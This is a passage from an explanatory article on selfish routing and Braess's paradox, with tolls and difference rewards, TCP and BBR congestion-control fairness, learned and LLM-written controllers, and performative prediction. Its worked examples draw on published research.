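| 2 / 2 / 2 | 92 | 92 | 92 | 552 |

The first traveller to switch comes from the route through P. Reaching P still costs him 30, but he then takes the new road at a cost of 11 and the road from Q to D at a cost of 40, because he is the fourth traveller on it. His total cost falls from 83 to 81. The two travellers who stay on his old route save 1 each because the road from P to D has one fewer traveller. For the three who were already using the road from Q to D, the cost rises by 10 each. He saves 2, the others lose a net 28, and the total cost for all travellers rises by 26.

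His switch also gives someone else a reason to follow. A traveller on the route through Q now has a cost of 93 and can reduce it to 92 by taking the new road. This saves her 1 but adds a net 29 to the others' total. All six would then prefer to return to the earlier cost of 83, but nobody can gain by moving alone, since a traveller who left the new road would have a cost of 93.

The new road looks good to any single traveller because the comparison assumes that everyone else keeps the same route and ignores their travel times. It also looks good in a test with light traffic. The travel time for a lone traveller falls from 61 to 31, and for two travellers who share the new route it falls from 61 to 52 each. When three travellers share it, the travel time is 73 each, although none of them had a travel time above 72 before.

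The same outcome arises without selfish users when a network protocol chooses routes by computing shortest paths, with delay as the distance. In *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) credit Eric Friedman with this observation.

### How large the loss can be

The 2/2/2 split is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no traveller can do better by changing only their own route. The usual measure of the damage is the price of anarchy, the highest ratio of total cost at equilibrium to the lowest possible total cost across some class of networks. In the six-traveller network, this ratio is 552 ÷ 498, or about 1.11.

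Roughgarden and Tardos proved that the ratio can never exceed 4/3 if costs are linear. This holds for a network of any size or shape, under four conditions:

- the cost of each link has the form ax + b, with neither a nor b negative
- each user is a negligible part of the traffic
- the amount of traffic is fixed, and all of it must travel
- the traffic has settled at an equilibrium

Six travellers are not negligible, but treating them as a divisible fluid gives the same splits and the same totals.

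The proof begins with a link's marginal social cost, the increase in total delay per extra unit of traffic, which is 2ax + b when each user's delay is ax + b. If x is the equilibrium load, the marginal social cost at half that load is 2a(x/2) + b = ax + b, which is the delay users compare at equilibrium. Halving the equilibrium traffic on every link therefore carries half the traffic with the least total delay. Let C be the total delay at equilibrium. The first half of the traffic contributes at least C/4, because halving the load divides the congestion part of the total by four and the rest by two. Each further unit adds at least the equilibrium delay, so the second half adds at least C/2, and no routing can have a total delay below 3C/4. For the six travellers, the first half contributes 193 and the second at least 276, so the total must be at least 469, and the true minimum is 498.

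A two-road example that goes back to Pigou reaches the bound exactly. Of two parallel roads, one always takes an hour, and the other takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. The second road is never slower, so everybody takes it and spends an hour. If half the drivers took each road, the average would be 45 minutes.

The bound also limits the benefit of closing roads. Every routing on the smaller network was already possible on the larger one, so if each road's travel time is a linear function of its traffic, a closure can cut total travel time by at most a quarter. Roughgarden and Tardos apply the same limit to a device that Cohen and Horowitz built from strings and springs. Two springs, joined end to end by a short string, hold up a weight, while two longer strings hang slack beside them. Cutting the short string makes the weight rise, because the springs then share the load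 instead of each carrying all of it. In any such device with a single weight, cutting strings or springs can raise the weight by at most a quarter of its original distance from the support.

The loss has no limit if costs can rise steeply. Suppose the second of Pigou's roads takes x^p hours. Everybody still uses it and spends an hour. With p = 10, sending 21% of the drivers by the constant road would make the other road much faster and cut the average time to about 17 minutes. The ratio of the two averages is then 3.5, and it grows without bound as p increases. This matters for real networks, where a link close to its capacity can slow down abruptly.

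Roughgarden and Tardos give a weaker guarantee for such cases. If costs are continuous and never fall as traffic grows, the total cost at equilibrium is no higher than the lowest possible total for twice as much traffic. The bound for linear costs is also weaker when individual users are large. *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues, 2019) gives a worst case of 2.5 when the number of users is finite and each takes a single route.

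### Charging for the harm to others

One correction is the tax Pigou proposed, set equal to the marginal external cost. If x travellers use a road and each takes time c(x), every traveller delays each of the x − 1 others by c(x) − c(x − 1), so the toll is (x − 1) × [c(x) − c(x − 1)]. The toll is 10(x − 1) on the 10x roads and x − 1 on the other roads.

At the 3/3 split, a traveller going through P has a delay of 83 and pays 20 + 2 in tolls, for a total of 105. Switching to the new road would mean a delay of 81 and tolls of 20 + 0 + 30, for a total of 131. The difference of 26 equals the increase in all travellers' combined delay that the first switch caused. 3/3 is now the only split from which nobody wants to move.

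The toll minimises delay, but it does not by itself make travellers better off. Each now bears 105 in delay and toll combined, compared with 92 at the old equilibrium. They gain only if the revenue is returned to them regardless of their route or spent on something they value.

A designer who controls the routing software can change each agent's objective instead of charging users. Wolpert and Tumer give each agent a difference reward, which is the system's total score minus the score it would have had without the agent or its action. They call their version the "wonderful life utility", after Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*.

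Since the totals are costs, the agent tries to make the difference small. Without one of the travellers who go through P, the total cost for the other five would be 393. If he goes through P, the total is 498, so his difference is 105. If he takes the new road, the total is 524 and his difference is 131. The toll gives the same figures, because both corrections count all the cost his presence adds.

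This works because the total without the agent stays at 393 whichever road he takes. Any change in his choice therefore changes his difference by exactly as much as it changes the true total, so he can't improve his own score by making the system worse.

A designer could achieve the same alignment by giving every agent the total as its reward, but Wolpert and Tumer advise against this in large systems. The total would change for thousands of reasons, and an agent that learns from experience could hardly tell which changes it had caused. Subtracting what the total would be without the agent removes much of that noise. The calculation also holds everyone else's behaviour fixed, so nobody has to predict how the others would have reacted to the agent's absence. But it must remove everything the agent's action affects, including later effects, or the alignment is no longer exact.

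### Where the corrections fall short

Roughgarden and Tardos show that charging each user the marginal external cost makes the equilibrium optimal if each user's traffic is negligible and each link's total cost, x·c(x), is convex, meaning that its slope never decreases as traffic grows. The toll can do harm when the number of users is finite.

Suppose there are two bridges and two drivers, and each driver lives near a different bridge. Crossing a bridge takes one minute alone or two minutes each if both drivers use it, and driving to the far bridge adds 1.9 minutes. The combined travel time is 2 minutes if both drivers use their near bridge and 5.8 minutes if both use their far one. Without tolls, a driver using the far bridge would switch, because sharing the near bridge takes 2 minutes and his current trip takes 2.9. With the toll, he also pays the equivalent of 1 minute for delaying the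 other driver, which brings the total for switching to 3 minutes, so he stays where he is. The drivers would have to switch together, and neither the toll nor the difference reward gives them a reason to, because each is calculated for one driver's change at a time.

Paccagnan and colleagues calculated how severe this weakness can be across all networks with finitely many users and linear costs. The marginal-cost toll makes the best equilibrium optimal, but the worst can have a total cost 3 times the minimum, compared with 2.5 times with no toll. The best toll that uses only a road's own cost function and load lowers the worst case to 2.012 times the minimum, and the best fixed charge lowers it to 2.15. A difference reward charges each agent the same amount as the marginal-cost toll, so its worst case is also 3 times the minimum. However, Paccagnan and colleagues cite earlier work which found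 that, in any one network, the marginal-cost toll approaches the optimum as the number of users grows.

Partial adoption is another difficulty. A company that runs a fleet of self-driving cars could have every car take into account the congestion it causes. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) notes that the inefficiency would disappear if all vehicles did this, but that a mixture of these vehicles and selfish ones can produce worse congestion than selfish vehicles alone. The paper's result that altruism improves congestion covers networks built only by joining roads end to end or side by side, which excludes Braess's network because of the road between P and Q.

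Designers have also used charges of this kind as blockchain fees and as taxes that a program learns to set for other agents.

### Wolpert and Tumer's simulations

Wolpert and Tumer tested their method on simulated networks of five to eighteen routers. Traffic entered in regular waves, and each wave reached its destinations before the next began. The cost of passing a router depended on its average load over a window of recent steps. They compared the average cost per packet over twenty runs, with and without extra links.

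The shortest-path routers had exact figures for the recent load on every router. Real routers work with older information because reports of congestion take time to arrive. For each option, a learning router searched its memory for the past situation most like the one that option would create, and used the reward that had followed as its prediction. It then chose the option with the highest predicted reward. The reward compared the total cost during the wave with what the cost would have been without any traffic to the same destination.

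In these selected results, the first three rows use the same roads as the six-traveller example but with fewer travellers, and the last row comes from a simpler network called Bootes.

| Network and load | Shortest path, before new link | Shortest path, after | Difference reward, before | Difference reward, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braess network, 2 | 61.00 | 52.00 | 61.10 | 51.69 |
| Braess network, 3 | 66.50 | 73.00 | 66.65 | 64.45 |
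| Braess network, 4 | 72.00 | 87.37 | 72.25 | 73.41 |
| Bootes, 2 and 1 | 8.07 | 10.40 | 8.07 | 7.88 |

Wolpert and Tumer report that shortest-path costs were up to 32% higher than under their method, which matches the Bootes row, but another row for a lighter load on the same network implies 41%. Across the 26 combinations of network, cost function and load in their tables, the new links raised the average cost in 18 under shortest-path routing and in 5 under the difference reward. These counts are weak evidence of how common the paradox is, because they chose the four networks for showing it under shortest-path routing.

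In the main experiments, the learner also had help from a setting called "steering", which determines how often a version of the method with full knowledge of all the loads chooses the route instead. It was set to 0.5. Wolpert and Tumer used steering to stand in for a better learning algorithm, because theirs was crude and never explored. Without steering, the method did about as well as shortest-path routing on the Braess network and worse on the largest network they describe. A little steering was enough on the others. The simulations therefore support the choice of reward more strongly than they support this particular learner, and they do not show how either would perform on a working network with irregular traffic.

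### Balancing today's load and ignoring tomorrow's

A system could count the delay to everyone now on the network and still omit something. Tumer and Wolpert (1999), in *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence*, prove this for load balancing, which they define as choosing routes to minimise the total cost of current traffic.

Tumer and Wolpert give an example in which a single router sends one packet at each step, over link A or link B, with no other traffic. If a fraction p of the last 1,000 packets went over A, the next packet costs p² on A and 1 − p on B. Load balancing picks the link with the lower cost for the current packet, so p settles where p² = 1 − p, at about 0.618. The long-run average cost is p³ + (1 − p)², which is about 0.382 at that point but reaches its minimum of about 0.369 at p = 0.549. Allowing for small fluctuations in p, they show that the average cost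 is at least 0.380 under load balancing and at most 0.371 under the better rule.

The gap of about 3% has the same cause as the harm on the roads. A packet sent over A raises the cost of using A for the next 1,000 steps, and that increase falls on the senders of later packets. Including it would raise the marginal cost of A to 3p² and that of B to 2(1 − p), and the two are equal at p = 0.549. Wolpert and Tumer left this effect out of their simulations. They treated the cost to later waves as zero so that routers could learn from each wave as soon as it ended, and they expected better results without that shortcut.

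### Evidence from real roads

In *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks*, Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2004) judge that traffic in real cities is probably closer to the selfish equilibrium than to the optimum, because drivers don't bear the delay they cause others. On the internet, operators choose most routes, but some schemes let end users pick their own paths, and Qiu and Yang describe these schemes as "selfish by nature".

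Direct evidence of Braess's paradox is harder to find. Writers often cite Stuttgart, where traffic improved when the city closed a newly built stretch of road in the late 1960s, and Seoul, where it improved after the removal of an urban expressway. Faster traffic after a closure is consistent with the paradox but does not establish it, because the theory assumes a fixed number of journeys and a closure can also lead people not to drive. After a fire destroyed a bridge in Rouen in 2012, for example, fewer cars crossed the river in total over the next two years.

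Navigation apps make drivers behave more as the model assumes, because they tell each driver which route is quickest. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated the apps' influence in Florence, Milan and Rome, using GPS data, road maps and the recommendations of leading providers. As more drivers followed the advice, traffic gathered on fewer roads. At full adoption, the diversity of routes was up to 14% lower than when everyone ignored the advice. Carbon dioxide emissions fell when a small share of drivers used the apps, but beyond a threshold that varied with the city and the service, the reduction shrank, disappeared or became an increase.

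As with the new road in Braess's paradox, the routing advice in these simulations can help the first drivers who follow it but become harmful once most of the city does. The simulations do not test the paradox itself, because no new road opened, and they measure emissions rather than delay. A provider that judged its app by trials with a small share of drivers would see only the benefit.

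## Sharing a link: internet congestion control, designed and learned

Routing determines which links a packet crosses. A sender also has to decide how fast to send, and on a busy link, sending faster increases everyone's delay. Software on each computer continually sets this speed through a procedure called congestion control.

The slowest link on a path is its bottleneck. When packets arrive faster than that link can carry them, the router holds them in a queue, and once the queue is full, the router discards any more that arrive. The receiver acknowledges the data it gets. If an acknowledgement takes too long to arrive, the sender treats the packet as lost and sends it again. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), long the main protocol for web pages, email and file transfers, relies on these retransmissions for reliable delivery. A flow is one sender's stream of packets, and a link's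 bandwidth is the amount of data it can carry per second.

### The congestion collapse of 1986

In October 1986, the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, which are 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. At the lower rate, a kilobyte of text takes more than three minutes to send instead of a quarter of a second. In *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, Jacobson (1988) traced such collapses largely to the way senders retransmitted data.

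Each sender estimated the round-trip time between sending a packet and receiving its acknowledgement, and sent the packet again if about twice that time passed without one. Jacobson found that this allowance was adequate only for loads of up to 30%. On a busier network delays vary widely, so senders retransmitted packets that were still waiting in a queue. The extra copies lengthened the queue, which increased delays and triggered more retransmissions. The link stayed busy, but much of its traffic was duplicates. In one trace of a connection starting up, the sender used only 35% of the available bandwidth for new data and sent some of the data five times.

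A retransmission helps the sender deliver its own data but makes everyone in the queue wait longer. Jacobson modelled the resulting queue growth as Lᵢ = N + γLᵢ₋₁, where L is the average queue length over an interval of about one round trip, N is the contribution of new traffic, and γ is the fraction left over from the previous interval, including the retransmissions it causes. γ is a feedback gain, the share of a change that returns as a further change in the same direction. If N is 10 packets and γ is 0.5, the queue settles at 20 packets. If γ is 1.2, the queue grows by more than a fifth in every interval and can stabilise only if senders slow down at least as quickly as it grows.

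### A rule that leads to equal shares

Jacobson's remedy treats a lost packet as a sign of congestion, since damage in transit was rare on most networks. Each sender has a window, which is the number of packets it may have in transit without an acknowledgement. Leaving aside the separate procedure for starting up, the sender adjusts the window by two rules:

- after each round trip without a loss, add one packet (additive increase)
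- after a loss, halve the window (multiplicative decrease)

Suppose flows A and B share a path that overflows when their packets in transit total 60. A starts with a window of 40 and B with 8, and both lose a packet at each overflow. After six round trips the windows are 46 and 14, and both senders halve them. From then on, an overflow occurs every fifteen round trips.

| Overflow | A before | B before | Gap | A after | B after |
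|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 14 | 32 | 23 | 7 |
| 2 | 38 | 22 | 16 | 19 | 11 |
| 3 | 34 | 26 | 8 | 17 | 13 |
| 4 | 32 | 28 | 4 | 16 | 14 |
| 5 | 31 | 29 | 2 | 15.5 | 14.5 |

Adding one packet to each window leaves the gap unchanged, while halving both windows halves it. If the senders instead increased their windows by a fixed percentage, A would always have more than three times as much as B. Jacobson's own reason for rejecting percentage increases was that they overshoot the available bandwidth, and a saturated network takes a long time to clear.

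Neither sender measures the other's traffic or has a goal of sharing equally. Their shares converge because both respond to the same losses in the same way, and because a cut takes more from the larger flow. Convergence therefore depends on both following the rule, and on their having similar round-trip times, since a flow with shorter round trips adds packets more often.

Jacobson tested the rule with four connections over a link that could carry 25 kilobytes per second. Without it, 4,000 of the 11,000 packets sent were retransmissions. One connection got 8 kilobytes per second, two got 5 and the last got 0.5, while needless duplicates used about 6. With the rule, the senders retransmitted 89 of 8,281 packets. Two connections got 8 kilobytes per second and two got 4.5. The slower pair sent to older receivers that acknowledged data in larger batches, which made the senders transmit in bursts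 and lose more packets.

He concluded that senders can keep traffic within a network's capacity but can't ensure that they share that capacity fairly, because only the routers where flows meet have enough information to do that.

### How BBR took a fixed share

In 2016, Google introduced BBR, a congestion control algorithm that departs from this rule. Cardwell (2022) explains in a proposed specification, *draft-cardwell-iccrg-bbr-congestion-control*, that loss has become a poor signal of congestion on many paths. For example, where queues are short, routers may drop packets even when the link has plenty of unused bandwidth.

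BBR instead estimates the bandwidth available to it and the shortest round-trip time, and sends at the estimated rate. Once every eight round trips, it sends 25% faster for one round trip to look for more bandwidth, then slower for the next to clear any queue it has created. If ten seconds pass without a shorter round trip, it cuts the data in transit to four packets for at least a fifth of a second and measures the round-trip time again. Google also capped the data in transit at twice the product of the two estimates, as a safeguard against delayed acknowledgements.

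An early test by Google put one BBR flow against one flow using CUBIC, a widely used form of TCP that backs off after losses. BBR took 40% of the link and CUBIC 60%, which looked fair, as Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues note in *Modeling BBR’s Interactions with Loss-Based Congestion Control* (2019). They showed that on a 10-megabit link with a deep queue, a single BBR flow still took about 40% when it competed with sixteen CUBIC flows. An equal share would have been 6%, and the CUBIC flows averaged less than 4% each.

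In their explanation, BBR overflows the queue when it speeds up to look for bandwidth, and all the flows lose packets. The CUBIC flows slow down, but BBR does not respond to losses, so it measures a higher delivery rate and adopts it. This continues until BBR reaches its cap.

The size of the cap determines BBR's share. Let c be the link's bandwidth, q the number of packets a deep queue can hold, and p the CUBIC flows' combined share of the link. The queue is nearly always full, so each flow's share of the queue matches its share of the link.

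1. BBR estimates its own bandwidth as (1 − p)c.
2. When it pauses to measure the shortest round-trip time, the other flows' pq packets remain in the queue, so it measures about pq/c.
3. Its cap is therefore 2 × (1 − p)c × pq/c, or 2p(1 − p)q.
4. It stops growing when its own packets in the queue, (1 − p)q, reach that cap, which happens at p = ½.

BBR therefore takes half the link whether it has one competitor or sixteen. Its regular pauses reduce the average to about 40%. When Ware and colleagues doubled the cap, the model predicted a share of 75%, and BBR's measured share rose to match. A fuller version of the model predicted BBR's throughput against CUBIC with a median error of 5%.

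Google designed BBR for high throughput and low delay, and nobody intended the cap to determine how connections share a link. Testing BBR against one competitor could not show that its share stayed the same as more were added. The effect mattered because BBR was the default for YouTube, which accounted for at least 11% of American internet traffic. Ware and colleagues also describe earlier studies in which BBR caused bursts of packet loss on links with short queues, leaving the older protocols almost no bandwidth.

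These results concern BBR's first version. The second was meant to fix the problem with short queues, and a third has followed. According to *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno* (2025), it remains unclear how far the conclusions from existing models apply as the protocol changes. The 40% figure is good evidence about the first version, but it does not measure current traffic.

### Measuring fairness and harm

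The usual measure of equal sharing is Jain's fairness index. For N flows with throughputs x₁ to x_N,

J = (Σxᵢ)² ÷ (N × Σxᵢ²).

Jain's fairness index is 1 when all flows get the same throughput and 1/N when one of N flows gets everything. Google's 40/60 result scores 0.96. With one BBR flow at 40% and sixteen others sharing the rest equally, the score is 0.32.

The index can look reassuring when there are only two flows, because it cannot fall below 0.5 and a two-to-one split of bandwidth still scores 0.9. It also omits delay and how much of the link the flows use. Two flows that each get 1 megabit per second on a 100-megabit link have a perfect score. If one application opens ten connections and its neighbour opens one, the first can take ten elevenths of the link and the score is still perfect.

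Harm measures how much a flow loses because of a competitor. Mbrice and Liu (2026), in *Fair-Aurora*, define it as

harm = (throughput alone − throughput with the competitor) ÷ throughput alone,

with negative values counted as zero. Like the difference reward, it compares what happened with what would have happened in the competitor's absence, but it counts only one flow's loss.

Some harm is unavoidable on a full link, so a harm figure needs a benchmark. A CUBIC flow that could fill the link alone suffers a harm of 0.5 when an identical flow takes an equal share. Suppose sixteen CUBIC flows have 6.25% of a link each. If BBR arrives and takes 40%, each of them loses 40% of its throughput. If another CUBIC flow arrives instead and takes an equal share, each loses about 6%, which is the benchmark for judging BBR's effect. Since the definition covers only throughput, a competitor that doubled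 everyone's delay without reducing their throughput would cause zero harm by this measure.

### Aurora, trained alone on a link

Aurora, which Jay and colleagues presented in 2019, is a neural network that learns congestion control by reinforcement learning. At regular intervals it receives recent statistics on delay and on the packets it has sent and had acknowledged, and it raises or lowers its rate by up to about 2.5%. Its reward is

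10 × throughput − 1,000 × latency − 2,000 × loss,

with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as a fraction. All three quantities describe its own flow, and it trained on simulated links with no other flows.

Mbrice and Liu's copy of Aurora used 93.8% of the capacity of a link whose bandwidth alternated between 20 and 40 megabits per second, while CUBIC used 65.5%. A developer who looked only at such tests would prefer Aurora.

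On a shared link, Aurora's reward can rise while the combined reward of all flows falls. Suppose Aurora takes 10 packets per second from another flow, and latency rises by 10 milliseconds and packet loss by one percentage point for both. Aurora gains 100 points for throughput and loses 30 for latency and packet loss, a net gain of 70. By the same formula, the other flow loses 130 points, so their combined reward falls by 60.

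Mbrice and Liu say that a 2024 paper by Liao and colleagues on Astraea, a controller intended to be fairer, found severe unfairness between Aurora flows. By their account, Jain's index fell below 0.5 when a second flow joined after the first had reached a high rate. The index cannot go below 0.5 for two flows, so either the experiment had more flows or the summary is inaccurate. The figure is therefore poor evidence of how unequal the shares were.

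### Attempts to make Aurora fairer

*Fair-Aurora* is a final report for a university course. Mbrice and Liu used a simplified simulator and trained each model with only one random seed, so small differences between their results may be due to chance. They reproduced Aurora and made three separate changes to its training:

- a penalty in the reward for exceeding an estimated fair share
- two extra inputs, an estimate of the number of competing flows and one of the flow's own share of the link
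- a loss penalty four times as large

One Aurora flow ran alone for 50 steps before a second, unmodified one joined. In other tests, the competing flow used CUBIC. The table shows the selected settings.

| First flow | Jain's index with an unmodified Aurora flow | Throughput relative to CUBIC | Harm to CUBIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Aurora | 0.901 | 9.5 times | 0.243 |
| Fair-share penalty | 0.876 | 13.0 times | 0.327 |
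| Extra inputs | 0.863 | 11.4 times | 0.284 |
| Larger loss penalty | 0.873 | 5.2 times | 0.122 |

The severe unfairness between Aurora flows did not appear. The unmodified pair averaged 0.901, and even the worst run scored 0.672. Mbrice and Liu suggest that training with up to 5% random loss made their version of Aurora back off quickly. They present a moderate fair-share penalty as the best of their changes, but every modified version scored below the unmodified pair. The comparison is also uneven because each modified flow competed with an unmodified one. A better test would have paired two flows with the same modification.

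The fair-share penalty also did not measure what the other flow was getting, because the penalised flow estimated the link's capacity from its own sending rate and delivery statistics. At the selected setting, the penalised flow still took 2.3 megabits per second and left 1.3 for its competitor. A penalty two and a half times as strong made the split more unequal, with 3.1 for the penalised flow, 0.4 for the other and an index of 0.638. Mbrice and Liu think the flow may have learned to claim bandwidth before the competitor arrived and then hold on to it, but they did not test this explanation.

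Against CUBIC, the same change raised Aurora's advantage from 9.5 to 13 times. The size of the penalty had been chosen from results against other Aurora flows, and CUBIC responds to congestion differently. A fairness term that works acceptably against one kind of competitor may therefore do harm against another.

The harm figures make the 9.5-fold advantage look less alarming. CUBIC had only about a tenth of the combined throughput, so if it had been able to fill the link alone, its harm would have been close to 0.9. The reported average was 0.243, which suggests that CUBIC often used little of the link even without competition. Random losses are a likely reason, because CUBIC treats them as congestion. The larger loss penalty cut Aurora's throughput by 0.68 megabits per second, but CUBIC gained only 0.13 and the rest went unused, which also suggests that competition was not all that held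 CUBIC back.

### Is the reward or the training to blame?

Neither Aurora's reward nor TCP's rule has a term for other flows, yet TCP's rule leads to equal shares under the right conditions. A more specific weakness of Aurora's reward is that it gives a large flow no stronger incentive to slow down than a small one. Suppose latency and loss depend only on the combined sending rate. Sending another packet per second then adds the same 10 points to any flow's score and subtracts the same penalties, however much the flow already sends. The flows can settle at a combined rate, but the reward doesn't favour any particular way of dividing it, so a flow that arrives first can keep its lead. This simplified calculation shows how inequality can persist without any flow lowering its own score.

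Tessler, Shpigelman and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control*, designed a reward that favours equal shares without measuring other flows:

−(target − (round-trip time ÷ round-trip time on an empty network) × √rate)².

The reward reaches its maximum of zero when the delay ratio times √rate equals the target. Flows that share a bottleneck have nearly the same delay ratio, so they can all reach the target only if they send at the same rate.

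For example, suppose the rate is a fraction of the link's capacity and the target is 1. Tessler and colleagues use an approximation in which the delay ratio grows with the square root of the number of flows, so with four flows at full load it is about 2. A flow using 36% of the link gets 2 × √0.36 = 1.2, which is above the target, so it should slow down. A flow using 16% gets 0.8 and should speed up, while a flow using 25% is exactly on target.

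Training also matters, because a controller that has only been alone on a link cannot have learned to recognise a competitor's arrival. But adding competitors was not enough when Tessler and colleagues trained Aurora with two flows in their data-centre simulator, as the sending rates never settled. Aurora's learning algorithm, PPO, also failed when they gave it the new reward.

The new reward worked with another algorithm, which calculates how to improve the controller directly from the reward's formula. Tessler and colleagues do not report results for that algorithm with Aurora's reward, so their experiments cannot separate the effect of the reward from that of the learning method. The experiments do show that neither multi-flow training nor a better reward is enough on its own.

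Even the successful controller, trained with two, four and eight flows, became less fair in larger tests. With 128 flows, the slowest ran at 95% of the fastest one's rate, but with 8,192 flows it ran at only 29%, although the controller still used 92% of the link. So a trained controller may remain far from equal shares, even though the proof shows that they are a stable outcome for this reward. The proof also assumes that every flow follows the same reward, which a company can arrange in its own data centre but nobody can arrange on the public internet.

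### Controllers written by language models

In *Congestion Control System Optimization with Large Language Models*, He, Gottipati and colleagues (2025) gave four language models the BBR congestion control code from MsQuic, Microsoft's implementation of the newer transport protocol QUIC. Each model proposed 3,000 modifications, of which between 138 and 1,663 compiled. The evaluator scored each working program by its relative gain in throughput minus ten times its relative increase in latency, averaged over 408 simulated conditions based on broadband, satellite and mobile networks.

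The best program raised throughput by 27% with almost no change in latency. Tuning BBR's existing settings had gained less than 10%. To measure throughput, one client downloaded a large file from one server for ten seconds, and a separate test with small requests measured latency. The score did not include the effect on competing flows, and the main results include no test with a competing flow.

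The winning programs might share a link with other traffic better or worse than BBR does. The best one from OpenAI's o1-preview model sends more slowly as losses increase, which could leave more bandwidth for CUBIC. The best one from GPT-4o raises its rate when its throughput is below its estimate of the available bandwidth. On a shared link, that could mean speeding up because another flow has taken some of the bandwidth. The evaluator could not distinguish these cases. Scores also omitted some effects of the evolved programs that AIChilles examined, but here the omitted effects may harm other people using the link.

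Rozen-Schiff, Schiff and Schmid (2026), in *Utility Function is All You Need*, included several connections in the score. They asked GPT-5 to write a utility function, a formula that rates a connection's recent speed, delay and losses. An existing protocol then adjusts the sending rate to increase that rating. They ran five connections together, with very different minimum speed requirements, and divided each connection's speed by its minimum. The score was the lowest of the five ratios, compared with the best attainable. If one connection needs 10 megabits per second and gets 4, its ratio is 0.4, and a surplus on the other four cannot make up for it.

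The best functions improved on an earlier hand-designed protocol by 37% to 142%, depending on the network. Rozen-Schiff and colleagues also report that pairs of connections with identical requirements shared the bandwidth fairly. However, both connections in each pair used the generated protocol, and the paper reports no measurements of competing CUBIC or BBR flows. A program scores worse if it starves one of its own five connections, but it could still raise its score by taking bandwidth from other users' connections.

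### A language model in control of a flow

In *CCA Reimagined*, Qin, Wang and Shangguan (2026) had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, set the window directly in a network simulator. They refined its written instructions by hand to balance throughput and delay. They also instructed the model to avoid crowding out other flows and to help a starved flow recover. In tests, the system cut latency by up to half compared with conventional algorithms, while reducing throughput by less than 0.3%.

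Qin and colleagues tested competing traffic. Three flows controlled by the language model converged on nearly equal throughput. When one flow used BBR instead, it dominated. In a simulation based on bandwidth recorded on a New York train, the BBR flow took 66% of the link and the other two took 22% and 11%.

The model could not distinguish a competitor's arrival from a drop in the link's bandwidth, since round-trip times rise and throughput falls in both cases. Slowing down is the right response to a drop in bandwidth, but when BBR is competing for the link, it gives BBR a larger share. Qin and colleagues then told the model to increase its window sharply when other flows seemed to be suppressing its own. BBR's share fell to 50%, and the other two flows' shares rose to 27% and 22%. Jain's fairness index for the three flows improved from 0.66 to 0.88, while the average round-trip time rose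 from 88.8 to 89.5 milliseconds.

The more aggressive instructions therefore made sharing fairer in this test, with little added delay. They could make sharing less fair with a flow that backs off more readily than BBR. Qin and colleagues report results for the revised instructions only against BBR, so the effect on the older forms of TCP is unknown.

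## When acting on a metric changes it: volume targets and the 2010 flash crash

A sender that speeds up lengthens the queue, which changes the delays it measures next. People who act on a forecast or a measurement can likewise change what they later observe. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out the mathematics for predictive models in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if acting on it influences the predicted outcome. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default on a loan might charge a high interest rate to cover the risk, which makes default more likely.

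### Stable and optimal predictions

Developers usually choose the model with the lowest average loss, or error, on a fixed set of data. With performative predictions there is no fixed set. Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with settings θ, and define its performative risk as

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(Z; θ) when Z is drawn from D(θ),

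where ℓ is the loss on a single case Z. Changing θ changes both the predictions and the cases on which they are scored.

A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that this model produces, so retraining it on those data would return the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data that it produces itself. The stable and optimal models can differ, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast.

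The coin can represent the bank's borrowers, with invented figures. Half the borrowers are risky and half are safe. If the bank forecasts a 50% chance of default for everyone, 60% of the risky borrowers and 40% of the safe ones default. For each percentage point the bank raises or lowers a group's forecast from 50%, that group's actual default rate rises or falls by 0.2 points. After seeing 60% of the risky group default, the bank raises its forecast for that group to 60%. The higher interest rate then pushes defaults to 62%. The bank retrains and forecasts 62%, and defaults rise to 62.4%. The process settles at the stable point of 62.5%, where forecast and outcome agree.

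The optimal forecast for the risky group is 66.7%, more than three points above the 63.3% who would then default. Its average squared error is still slightly lower (0.2333 compared with 0.2344) because the harsher terms make defaults easier to predict. For the safe group, the optimal forecast is too low by the same amount. These forecasts are optimal only in terms of the loss, which omits what happens to the borrowers, so a bank that minimised performative risk would have a reason to make risky customers default more predictably.

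### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. ε is the most the data can shift per unit change in the model's settings, β is the most the slope of the loss can change per unit change in the data or the settings, and γ is the loss's minimum curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises away from the best settings.

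The proof compares two models a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most εd, so the losses minimised in the next round of training have slopes that differ by at most βεd. Because each loss curves by at least γ, their lowest points are at most εβd/γ apart. Each round therefore multiplies the distance between the models by at most εβ/γ, and the models draw together if εβ/γ is below 1.

Without such a condition, retraining may never produce a stable model. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever an app forecasts a chance of a jam of one half or more, and all use it when the forecast is lower. A forecast of 1 empties the road, so the retrained model forecasts 0, which fills it again. The forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable forecast exists.

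Settling also doesn't guarantee a good result. Stable and optimal models are close together if the data respond weakly enough to the model, but *Performative Prediction* gives an example in which they are not close. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) points out that when ε is between γ/2β and γ/β in that example, methods for finding a stable point converge to the model with the highest performative risk.

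Later work has made stability easier to reach. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, describes a form of retraining that discourages large jumps from one model to the next. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of continuously learning algorithms converges to stability, provided that their average loss per round approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. This result makes the difference between stable and optimal more important, because ordinary learning methods tend towards the stable point whether or not it is a good one.

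### Feedback gain

The bank's retraining has a feedback gain, as the queues in Jacobson's model did. If the gain g is between 0 and 1, a change of one unit returns as a further g, then as g², and so on, and the total response is

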